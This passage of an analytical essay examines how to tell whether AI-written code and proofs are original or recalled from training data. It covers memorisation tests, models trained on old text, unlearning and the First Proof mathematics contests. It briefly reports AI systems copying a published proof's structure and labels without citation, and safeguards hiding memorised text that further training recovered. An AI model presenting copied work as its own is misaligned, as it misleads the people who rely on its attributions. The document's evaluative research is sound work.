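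A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions. The later version's completion behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, its text was not close to the original's, and the earlier version's completion did not behave like the original. The third condition excludes functions that any competent programmer would write the same way.

One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model wrote code that was structured quite differently but still gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version wrote something unrelated that matched on none. Arbitrary values can't be worked out from a function's name, so the later version had learned them.

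Across four models, this happened with 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions. These shares are small, but Meeus and colleagues had selected functions with distinctive logic, and the largest model they tested, OLMo-3-32B, is far smaller than the models behind current agents. It memorised more than the 7-billion-parameter version. For OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. About two thirds of the text matches behaved differently from the original, often because they shared only boilerplate.

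The later version had also trained on more code in general, so some of the apparent recall may reflect greater skill, though skill doesn't explain the cities. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which is hard to avoid without training a second model from scratch.

Requiring a model to write in a different language from the original program's might stop it from reciting code. Yang and colleagues tried this in ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed.

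This doesn't show how much each model had been reciting, even though Claude models later showed the most overlap in E2E-SWE and GPT models very little. Agents had already chosen a different language in half of the original runs, so the rule affected only the other half. It also pushed them towards Python, whose share rose from 36% to 51% of runs, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some models simply work better in Python than in the languages they choose for themselves. Opus 4.6, the only model in both studies, did worse under the rule but had no E2E-SWE task with more than 50% overlap. A new language also rules out only word-for-word recitation, since Lattner still recognised LLVM in the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in Rust.

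Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* instead screens its target programs for signs that models remember them. Epoch AI, a research group, built the benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Agents rebuild 25 open-source programs offline and, as in ProgramBench, may run the originals but not read their code. In one impressive result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251 and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

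Agents succeeded on several programs for which the screen found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some for which it did. Memorisation that the screen can detect was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epoch AI infers that memorisation did not dominate the results but says it cannot rule out a contribution, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. This is quite reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but certifying a particular rebuilt program would require knowing whether that program was memorised, and how well the screen can show that depends on how much it can miss.

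### Text that stays hidden until somebody looks for it

Research on books suggests that extraction tests can miss much of what a model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what a model's weights contain, from extraction, which means getting the model to write that text out. If a model writes out a long and distinctive passage, the passage must have been in its weights, but it may be there even if the model doesn't write it out. Models memorise only some of their training data, so each work needs its own test.

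An auditor can also miss a passage by chance. If a model produces it on 1% of attempts, it will probably not appear when the auditor tries once. The auditor would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A team of agents that runs for two weeks makes far more attempts than that, so it could produce a passage the auditor missed.

Companies also train their products to avoid reciting protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models and extracted large parts of well-known novels from some of them, including nearly a whole book in a few cases. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, found that after further training, three commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of certain copyrighted books that were not in that training, with single passages of more than 460 words.

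The books must have been in the weights before the extra training, and the usual safeguards had hidden them. A famous novel is an extreme case, because it appears in the training data many times and most source code does not. Still, these results weaken any argument that a work isn't in a model's weights because the model failed to recite it, including arguments based on Claude's patchy description of chardet.

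### What kind of recall defeats origination

Nearly all public software has probably been used to train some model, so whether a model's code counts as original depends heavily on which kinds of recall are allowed. People in these disputes hold roughly three positions. Nobody doubts that human experts can produce original work, so a reasonable standard should also make sense when applied to them.

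The strictest position is that any exposure to the target work rules out a clean-room rewrite. In *How to check copyright?* (2025), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one programmer argued that a model trained on all the code on GitHub cannot write the new program in a clean room. He recalled that when some Windows source code leaked, developers of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, were told not to look at it in case it "tainted" them. In *Why not contribute? (to GCC)* (2010), Mark Mielke describes a similar precaution at his employer, which separated programmers who worked on code under the GPL, a licence related to the LGPL, from those who did not, so that not even "a faint memory" could pass between them.

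This rule goes too far when applied to people. Under it, Lattner could not have originated Clang, because he had studied GCC. As antirez points out, programmers often read several existing versions of a program before writing their own, and take strong inspiration from them without copying. A mathematician who glanced at a proof thirty years ago, forgot it and then found a different one would get no credit for the new proof.

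The rule makes more sense as a rule about evidence. farnz, another participant in the LWN discussion, replied that a developer who uses a model can no longer argue that the author never had access, but can still argue from the code itself. Wine developers could keep the first argument because few people had seen the Windows code, and those people knew they had. Developers who use a language model normally lose it for anything public. Exposure therefore prevents a clean room from certifying that the model originated the work, though the model may still have done so.

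At the other extreme, a rule could count only verbatim copying. A program can check this, and the C compiler would probably do well. But a student who copies a proof and renames every variable has not found the proof. The same applies to the proposal in Gupta and Pruthi's study that renamed a weighted adjacency matrix, and to the function with the cities. The rule would also flag people who did nothing wrong. One of Davidian's microcode sequences was identical to NEC's because the processor left him so little choice.

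The remaining position is that origination fails when a model reproduces particular choices of the target that neither the task nor common practice would have led it to make. This fits how people judge experts. Lattner could have learned from GCC how compilers generally assign variables to registers and still have written Clang himself. If he had rebuilt one of GCC's routines from memory, with the same order of steps and the same arbitrary limits, that routine would still have been GCC's.

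The *Altai* test sorts programs in a similar way, but it filters out ideas, which have to count in a claim of origination. Someone who remembers the decisive idea of a proof and works out the details has not originated the solution.

The E2E-SWE projects at 98% fail this standard, as they would any of the three. SSA does not count against the C compiler, since Carlini asked for it and compilers commonly use it. GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg are particular to LLVM, but they are only names and wouldn't by themselves show that Claude took the code behind them. Nobody has sorted the tens of thousands of lines that fall between these clear cases.

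The sorting is difficult even in principle when many programs do the same thing. Meeus and colleagues found that functions their largest model had memorised in behaviour but not in text had an average of about 83 near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. C compilers must be an extreme example. A choice that appears in dozens of programs is closer to common practice than to the property of any one of them, even though the model still got it from its training data.

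In *How to check copyright?*, stefanha (2025) calls the comparison with human experts a false equivalence, because a developer who borrows code can look up its source and licence, whereas a model supplies code without that information. This difference is real, but people don't reliably report their sources either. George Harrison, for example, could not have named the song he was drawing on. The amount of recall is a bigger difference. An expert who had read a 7,000-line project once, years ago, could describe its design and perhaps a few clever tricks. Nobody would call it expertise if 98% of his version matched the original word for word.

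So the same standard can apply to people and models, but it requires different evidence for each. An investigator can ask an engineer which works he has read and usually get a short list. It is safer to assume that a model was trained on everything public, and to ask whether it would have made the same choices without the target work. Meeus and colleagues could answer that for single functions because the developers of their models had published earlier versions. Answering it for the C compiler would require training a model as capable as Opus 4.6 on data without any C compilers or the textbooks and forum posts that explain how they work.

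## Language models trained only on text from before a certain date

Modern training data that contains nothing about compilers would be hard to collect, but keeping out a discovery is simpler in principle. If a developer trains a model only on text written before the discovery, the model cannot have learned it from its training data.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said he would ask whether an AI could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, from "the same amount of information that Einstein had" in the 1900s. At the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on 17 February 2026, he suggested training a system with "a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it could find the theory. IISc's transcript, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, gives the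 theory's date as 1950, presumably a slip for 1915. Hassabis thought success was still a few years away.

He means this as a test of whether an AI has all the cognitive abilities of a human. A success would also be very strong evidence that the AI originated the result, provided nothing from after 1911 had reached the model.

The choice of cutoff year matters a lot. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already used curved spacetime, though its equations for gravity were wrong. The test would therefore be much easier for a model trained on text up to the end of 1913 than for one with a 1911 cutoff.

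### The models built so far

Several groups have trained models on old text, mostly to study history or how language models learn. The main ones are below. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
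| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens | Before 1905 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | About 1900 |

The University of Zurich's History LLMs project built Ranke-4B for research in the humanities and social sciences, according to daily.dev. The model has five versions with different cutoff dates, which can be compared to check for leakage. The 1929 version should be able to answer some questions about general relativity, and if the 1913 version answers them just as well, its training data probably includes later text.

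*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works were out of copyright in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's library.

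Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a programming language from 1991. The models had to learn it from a few example programs in the prompt and had 100 tries at each problem. They solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a very small example of origination because the old text contained no Python, but with 100 tries, the model could easily have found such a small change by luck.

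The developer Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's test with GPT-1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version he trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The model received evidence about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), radioactive decay and the glow of hot objects, and had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for them. It scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

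Despite its name, GPT-1900 may have been trained on some of the explanations. Hla built his physics models on a version that had further training on physics texts from before 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck published his explanation of the glow of hot objects in 1900. Hla also made a stricter series trained only on pre-1900 text, and *GPT-1905*, which has a cutoff just before Einstein's papers on special relativity and light.

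### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to dates in library records. The record for a journal or other series may give the year of the first volume, so their filter accepted volumes published after the cutoff if the series had started before it. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a US government series on minerals that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

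The model dated the Czechoslovak republic to 27 November, while the mineral report gives 18 October. A model can therefore reproduce leaked knowledge inaccurately, and a reader could easily mistake a garbled account of a later theory for the model's own first attempt.

In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), Daniel Göttlich of the Ranke team called leakage "one of our fears" and explained that the team drops documents with doubtful dates. If a document has several possible dates, they use the latest. This excludes some text that really is old, but it is sensible when one modern book could contain the answer.

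A correctly dated book can also contain newer material, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes, and scanning can add text too. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern preface to a Victorian physics book could easily mention Einstein and expose the model to ideas from after its cutoff date.

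Software converts page images of old books into text for training, and this step can introduce modern information. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcribers tend to do this, though they are more accurate than older software.

Modern influences can also enter after pretraining, when developers tune a model to answer questions instead of mainly continuing whatever text it receives. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score talkie's answers, then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern traits. After tuning, an earlier version tended to write articles as lists.

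Luo and colleagues were stricter about the answers they used for tuning. Each answer could contain only words from a particular passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any that broke this rule. Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and modern models helped choose which answers to keep. The rule would block a term like "black hole", but a modern model could still favour old passages that happen to point towards later ideas.

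Finally, the experimenter knows the answer and can reveal it in the prompt. Astronomers in 1911 could not explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and they also had trouble explaining the motions of the Moon and Encke's comet. General relativity later explained Mercury's drift, but the Moon's apparent irregularities came largely from changes in the Earth's rotation, and the comet's from gas escaping its surface. An experimenter who mentions only Mercury therefore reveals which of the three puzzles calls for a new theory of gravity, and one who asks whether gravity could be a kind of geometry reveals even more.

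The experimenter's knowledge can also affect how they judge the answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a narrow frontier of plausible conjectures, but concludes that some false conjectures lie there too. A model might therefore produce hundreds of ideas about gravity, and a physicist who picks the one resembling general relativity would leak the answer through that choice. Rewards during reinforcement learning can also leak the answer if the grader knows it. A fairer test would fix the prompt and the scoring in advance, use only evidence available at the cutoff, and count every answer.

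### Testing for leaks by asking about the future

One common test measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from before and after its cutoff. A language model gives each possible piece of text a probability $p$, and for a description that is $n$ bytes long,

$$\text{surprise in bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p}{n}.$$

A lower score means that the text was easier for the model to predict. Luo and colleagues scored 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. The average score for talkie's base model rose from 1.14 for events before its cutoff to 1.61 for later ones, and TypewriterLM's rose from 1.24 to 1.60. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise over the same period.

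This shows that the cutoffs largely worked, but an average over hundreds of events would hardly change if the model had read about three of them. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the looser of their two scoring rules, an answer counted if it included something correct that was not in the question. By that rule, the tuned talkie showed knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The tuned TypewriterLM that did better of the two under the stricter rule scored 20.3% and 0.6% under the looser one.

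Those leak rates are low partly because the models often fail to recall even events from before their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM's recall rate for later events is about 3% of its rate for earlier ones, which is a better measure of the leak than 0.6%. The 3% is rough because a few correct answers may be lucky guesses. TimeCapsuleLLM got almost nothing right about either period, so finding no leaks is very little evidence that it has none.

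The test can miss training data from after the cutoff, as GPT-1900 shows. Its tuned version showed knowledge of only 0.2% of later events, and of none under the stricter rule, which also required the correct year. Yet *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard base model, apparently the one behind the tuned version in this test, "includes some post-1900 data".

Tuning also complicates the results. Before tuning, talkie answered correctly about 8.8% of earlier events and 0.3% of later ones. Both rates rose after tuning, the earlier-event rate by more. This suggests that tuning mostly made talkie better at using what it had already learned in its answers, though the later-event rates are based on only about three correct answers before tuning and nine after.

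General questions about history are also a poor way to check whether a particular theory leaked into the training text. Before running Hassabis's test, an auditor should ask the model about the 1919 eclipse expedition that measured the bending of starlight, and search the training text for mentions of it. Luo and colleagues released their corpus along with the model, so outsiders can do both. Searching the text provides better evidence than questioning the model, although it won't find an idea expressed in unfamiliar words.

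### Why a weak model's failure says little

Old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Luo and colleagues had to train on their 54 billion tokens about two and a half times over to get enough training. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

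The resulting models are weak. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, because most questions have four options. Luo and colleagues see TypewriterLM's result as a sign of real reasoning ability because it is close to that of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but GPT-2 XL's score of 28.2% is also close to chance. The larger talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%.

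Some of the gap between these models and modern ones comes from the tests. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" of the same design trained on web text, removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved talkie's disadvantage on knowledge. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which still left the modern model 14 percentage points ahead.

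These models also contain less knowledge of physics than Einstein had. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from published in German. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, though some of the Harvard books also cover science.

It would be unsurprising if talkie or TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, and the failure would be almost no evidence about whether a stronger system could find it, though a success would be much more informative. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much more capable than talkie but far less capable than current agents.

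A more recent cutoff leaves more text to train on. DatedGPT is a family of models with cutoffs in different recent years, built mainly to test predictions without hindsight. These models have only about 1.3 billion weights, but larger ones are possible. The drawback of a recent cutoff is that recent discoveries often have many close forerunners, so a developer must check how much of the idea was already in print.

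### Disguising an old problem for a modern model

Giving an ordinary model an old scientific problem with the names changed would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried something similar with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing evidence. Einstein did this with equations that Lorentz had explained through the aether, a medium once thought to fill space. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the researchers replaced them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

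The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling the episodes instead of judging them. Recall could plausibly explain the result for quasicrystals, where accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. But accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five episodes that were constructed controls, which the model presumably could not have read about. Changing the names may therefore also remove information that helps the model judge an episode without recalling it.

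The model was right every time on the Lorentz and Einstein episode, even with the names removed. It might have judged well or recognized the episode, and the score doesn't show which. A strong modern model would presumably recognize more disguised episodes, so disguising them is no substitute for removing the knowledge.

### Leaving one result out of training

A developer could instead train on modern text and leave out only the target result and everything derived from it. This would keep most of the data, so the model could be much stronger than talkie, but it is difficult to find everything derived from the result.

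A cutoff date before a discovery automatically removes the texts that derive from it, because they were all written later. Someone removing general relativity from modern data would have to recognise its traces in texts on black holes, cosmology, science fiction and satellite navigation. The clocks on GPS satellites gain about 45 microseconds a day because gravity is weaker at their height. An engineering manual might give the correction for this without mentioning Einstein, and training on that manual would still expose a model to one of the theory's predictions.

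Exclusion is more practical for an obscure lemma that appears in a dozen papers. Even then, the developer would have to search for versions in different notation, later generalisations, and textbook exercises that state the result without naming it. Retraining a large model for every result would be extremely expensive, so most tests of this kind would probably use small models or vary only the final portion of the training data.

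### Making a model forget a result

Unlearning tries to avoid the cost of starting again by changing the weights of a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. Developers usually want this for privacy, copyright or safety. Robert Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it to test discovery. The paper sets out the idea without running an experiment. It has four main steps:

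1. Choose a target, such as a theorem or algorithm, and list its "forget-closure". This includes the result itself, paraphrases, lemmas that lead to it, and indirect chains of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it.
2. Change the weights to remove all of this, for instance by training the model to become worse at predicting the relevant text.
3. Check for leftovers with paraphrased and indirect questions, by looking for traces in the model's internal activity, and by seeing whether a little further training brings the knowledge back. Also check that unrelated abilities survive.
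4. Give the model permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the target again. A proof checker or hidden tests decide whether it succeeds.

One of Yang's suggested targets is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text. If a match fails partway through, the algorithm uses repetitions within the word to avoid checking the same letters again. Suppose unlearning removes this algorithm but misses Aho–Corasick, a later one that searches for many words at once. A model that still has Aho–Corasick can apply it to a single word and get essentially the algorithm that was meant to be removed. This would pass the tests as a successful derivation, although the main idea came from training.

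Yang also warns that unlearning may only suppress knowledge, much as the safeguards in commercial models hid books that further training brought back. Sometimes the right prompt can restore it. A rederivation test might restore it by accident, since the model makes many attempts, sees hints of the right structure and gets feedback from a proof checker. An observer could then mistake gradual recall for working out a proof.

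Even a small amount of leftover knowledge matters if real discovery is rare. Suppose a model can derive the target without recalling it in one run out of 100, but recovers a suppressed memory of it in five. About five out of every six successes would then be recall. An audit could easily miss a memory that surfaces in only 5% of runs.

Removing too much causes the opposite problem. In mathematics, the axioms imply every theorem that can be proved from them, so "everything that leads to the target" has no natural stopping point. Yang's closure also includes chains of reasoning that would let the model reconstruct the target, but reconstructing the target is the task being tested. Someone has to decide which lemmas are part of the answer and which the model may start from, and that decision largely determines how hard the test is.

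Yang goes too far in suggesting that a failed derivation would show that the model's knowledge was never truly generative. The unlearning might have damaged a skill that any mathematician would need for the proof, and a test of unrelated abilities could easily miss that damage. A developer could check the unlearning method by training a small model without the target and comparing it with an otherwise identical model that was trained on the target and then put through unlearning. If the second model rediscovers the target far more often, it probably retains part of it.

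## Mathematics problems whose answers were not public

If an answer was never in a model's training data, nobody has to remove it. Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it, and an AI that proves the same result during those months cannot have copied the published proof.

### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 looked up

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each one open or solved. GPT-5 located existing solutions in the literature to some of the problems marked open, but in October 2025 OpenAI staff presented those problems as solved by GPT-5.

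The search was useful. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when it gave him a reference for one problem he asked about. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI, then used it to locate lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The mistake was in the description, since "open" on Bloom's site means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and a model can "find" a solution by working it out or by looking it up.

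Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public page that records what AI has contributed to these problems. It lists results found in the existing literature separately from new proofs, and it separates proofs with no known predecessor from those where somebody later found one. Tao also distinguishes collaborations in which AI supplied a crucial calculation or proved a key step from papers that people wrote mostly by traditional means, with AI helping on code, references or pictures. In the months after October 2025, AI helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

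A problem's category can change as people keep searching the literature, as Feng and colleagues found with problems 397 and 1089. When an AI solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, Tao called it a milestone because in most earlier cases a solution had later turned up in the literature. But he noted that the AI had received feedback on a first attempt, that the site's users had reconstructed what Erdős meant to ask, and that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

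Mathematicians with an unpublished proof usually know whether they have shown it to anyone, so they can judge whether the answer was public better than anyone searching the literature can.

### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians tested AI on ten questions from their own unpublished research, in fields from numerical linear algebra to symplectic geometry (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less. Most of the questions came from lemmas, which are intermediate steps in longer arguments. The mathematicians published the questions on 5 February, posted the answers in encrypted form, and released the readable answers on 13 February.

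Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Anyone who saved the encrypted file on 5 February could later use the key to check that it contained the published answers. This shows that the mathematicians had their answers by 5 February and did not change them after seeing the AI systems' output. Unless the key leaked, any solution that existed before the key was released cannot have come from the file.

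Somebody outside the project has to save the encrypted file, because otherwise the organisers could replace it. Some ciphers also let a dishonest author claim later that the file contained a different answer. In the simplest one, the encrypted file is $c = m \oplus k$, where $m$ is the message, $k$ is a random key of the same length, and $\oplus$ combines them bit by bit. The author can announce the key $k' = c \oplus m'$, which decrypts the file to a different message $m'$. Ciphers with short keys make this much harder, and hash-based commitments are designed to prevent it.

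Encryption protected only the official answers. The organisers invited people to share their attempts online, so by the end of the week an AI with web access might have come across somebody else's proof.

### Who submitted answers and how much people helped

According to the project's website, an AI had to produce its proof autonomously, without relying on people for "any mathematical idea or content" or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The organisers allowed web searches and asked participants to share complete transcripts if they could. But the first round was an informal experiment, and Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *First Proof Second Batch* that they neither enforced rules nor graded the solutions. The counts of correct answers therefore come from the submitters and the experts they consulted.

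The organisers had run their own tests on 4 and 5 February with Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct, while most of the others had serious gaps or errors. Google DeepMind and OpenAI then submitted answers from stronger systems.

| | Google DeepMind's Aletheia | OpenAI's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions judged correct or probably correct | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
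| Human input while solving | None | Suggested strategies and requests to clarify |
| Selection by people | Better of two answers | Best of a few attempts on some questions |
| Prompts | Published in full | Examples that simulate the real ones |
| Answers sent or published | 52 minutes before the deadline | 1 minute after the deadline |

By these assessments, the two systems together solved eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3. Question 8 is the least certain, because two of the seven experts Google DeepMind consulted considered Aletheia's proof incomplete. OpenAI first thought its answer to question 2 was probably correct, then withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary.

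In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that they pasted the questions into Aletheia unchanged. Gemini 3 Deep Think then checked each result and wrote it up, using a prompt they had fixed in advance. They ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models and used their own expertise to choose between the answers. They published both sets of answers, so readers can see how much this choice mattered. One version solved four questions and the other five, counting question 8, and choosing the better answer each time raised the total to six.

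They also e-mailed their answers to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February, and Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, later confirmed that the answers existed before the deadline. This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on Google's own records.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a less controlled process. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. Staff also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs. OpenAI acknowledges that this was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

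Tamara Kolda, one of the organisers, says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that this human input broke the project's rules, and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* also calls it "rule-breaking human prompting". Feng and colleagues found the rules less clear. They suggest that a request for clarification could be acceptable if the submitter publishes the whole exchange and observers agree that it contains no mathematical ideas. This test is sensible, but nobody can apply it to simulated prompts. Advice about which strategy to retry also goes beyond a request for clarification. If a model has eight plausible strategies, an expert who picks out the right one saves it a lot of searching.

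OpenAI's model was also still in training that week, so its weights were changing while the questions were public and people were posting attempts. OpenAI researcher James Lee says that it could already solve questions 9 and 10 on the first weekend and solved at least three more as training continued. It most likely solved more because it was getting better at mathematics in general, but ruling out a leak would require a record of what it trained on between 5 and 13 February, which OpenAI's post doesn't provide. The official answers are a less likely source of a leak, since nobody could have rewritten several long proofs in the minute between the deadline and OpenAI's publication.

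Individuals also took part. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records about 48 hours of work by a participant named Joe with two copies of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. It prints excerpts from his actual prompts and marks where the strategy changed. This shows more of the human contribution than OpenAI's simulated examples do, but the excerpts are still a selection.

### What was already online

The organisers wrote that their answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum. Their comments on the AI solutions show that this was not entirely true, and that material closely related to several questions had already been published.

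| Question | Already public | What the AI systems did in the organisers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A very short sketch of the proof, on Martin Hairer's homepage | ChatGPT cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof |
| 5 | An earlier paper whose outline the official proof follows | Both models followed much the same outline, with some details garbled |
| 9 | A 2024 theorem covering a simpler case | One run gave an essentially correct answer after being told not to search the web |
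| 10 | The main idea of the AI's solution, in a 2016 paper | The best answer was correct and faster than the official method |

Question 10 shows most clearly that keeping one answer secret does not stop an AI from finding a different answer in published work. Kolda, who posed the question, found that the AI's method needed less computation than hers and used an insight she had missed. She then searched for a few technical terms and found the main idea in the 2016 paper. The AI cannot have copied Kolda's answer, which was secret and less efficient, but it may well have taken a better one from the literature.

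For question 9, the instruction not to search makes the web a less likely source, but the model may have learned the 2024 theorem in training. The model's proof differed from the one by Joe Kileel, who posed the question. Extending a theorem to a harder case takes some work, though Kileel says a model that knew the earlier paper would have a "warm-start".

Aletheia's answer to question 7 is better evidence that an AI worked out a proof itself. Shmuel Weinberger had listed the question as an open problem in a 2023 book, and he and two colleagues later solved it without publishing the proof. All three experts whom Google DeepMind consulted judged Aletheia's proof correct. Aletheia also used far more computation on this question than on any earlier problem, which would be surprising if it had reproduced a memorized answer.

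The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." Anyone who claims that an AI originated a proof therefore has to specify which earlier work counts as the target.

### What the later rounds changed

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no human input and no second attempt. The organisers then published the prompts, logs, source code and costs. Outsiders no longer had to rely on a company's own account of how many attempts it had made or what its staff had typed.

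Thirty experts graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system solved each of seven problems, and none made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

The organisers also handled the questions more carefully in the second round. While preparing the first, they had typed questions into commercial chatbots with data sharing for training switched off, but by their account Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI unless the provider kept no data. The organisers tried each problem on several models before the test and dropped two, one because it reduced immediately to a published result and one because an AI search found a reference that quickly led to the answer. They couldn't run this check on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which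 later took part in the test, because it was not available without data retention.

Before the test, each contributor also wrote a statement about what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The statement for Problem 2 was especially useful. Richard Schwartz, who wrote it, had recently settled an old question about the Möbius band, the loop made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip's length must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times its width. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about surfaces made of flat triangles that stretch in certain directions and shrink in others.

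Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. An AI would have to invent its own proof or translate his. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Two adapted his argument closely, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing his paper. The third cited it but did not acknowledge how closely half of its solution followed his.

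The problem doesn't require those four letters, so they are strong evidence of copying, like the needless instructions in the *Uniden* case. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. All three solutions still received passing grades, because the grade depended on whether the mathematics was correct. On Problem 5, by contrast, one system impressed the referees with a novel approach that differed from the human solution.

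In the third round (October 2026), referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers could now receive negative scores, so systems had a reason to leave a question blank. First Proof (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, although ProofCouncil is built mainly on Astra. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists ProofCouncil's developers, who are mostly academics, and links to the logs for all five systems.

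That openness is still unusual. Also in October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, drawn from about 4,000 that it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. The rest came with no prompts and no account of the attempts. Computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results, which helps establish that they are correct but does not show what the model was given.

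### Hints in the question

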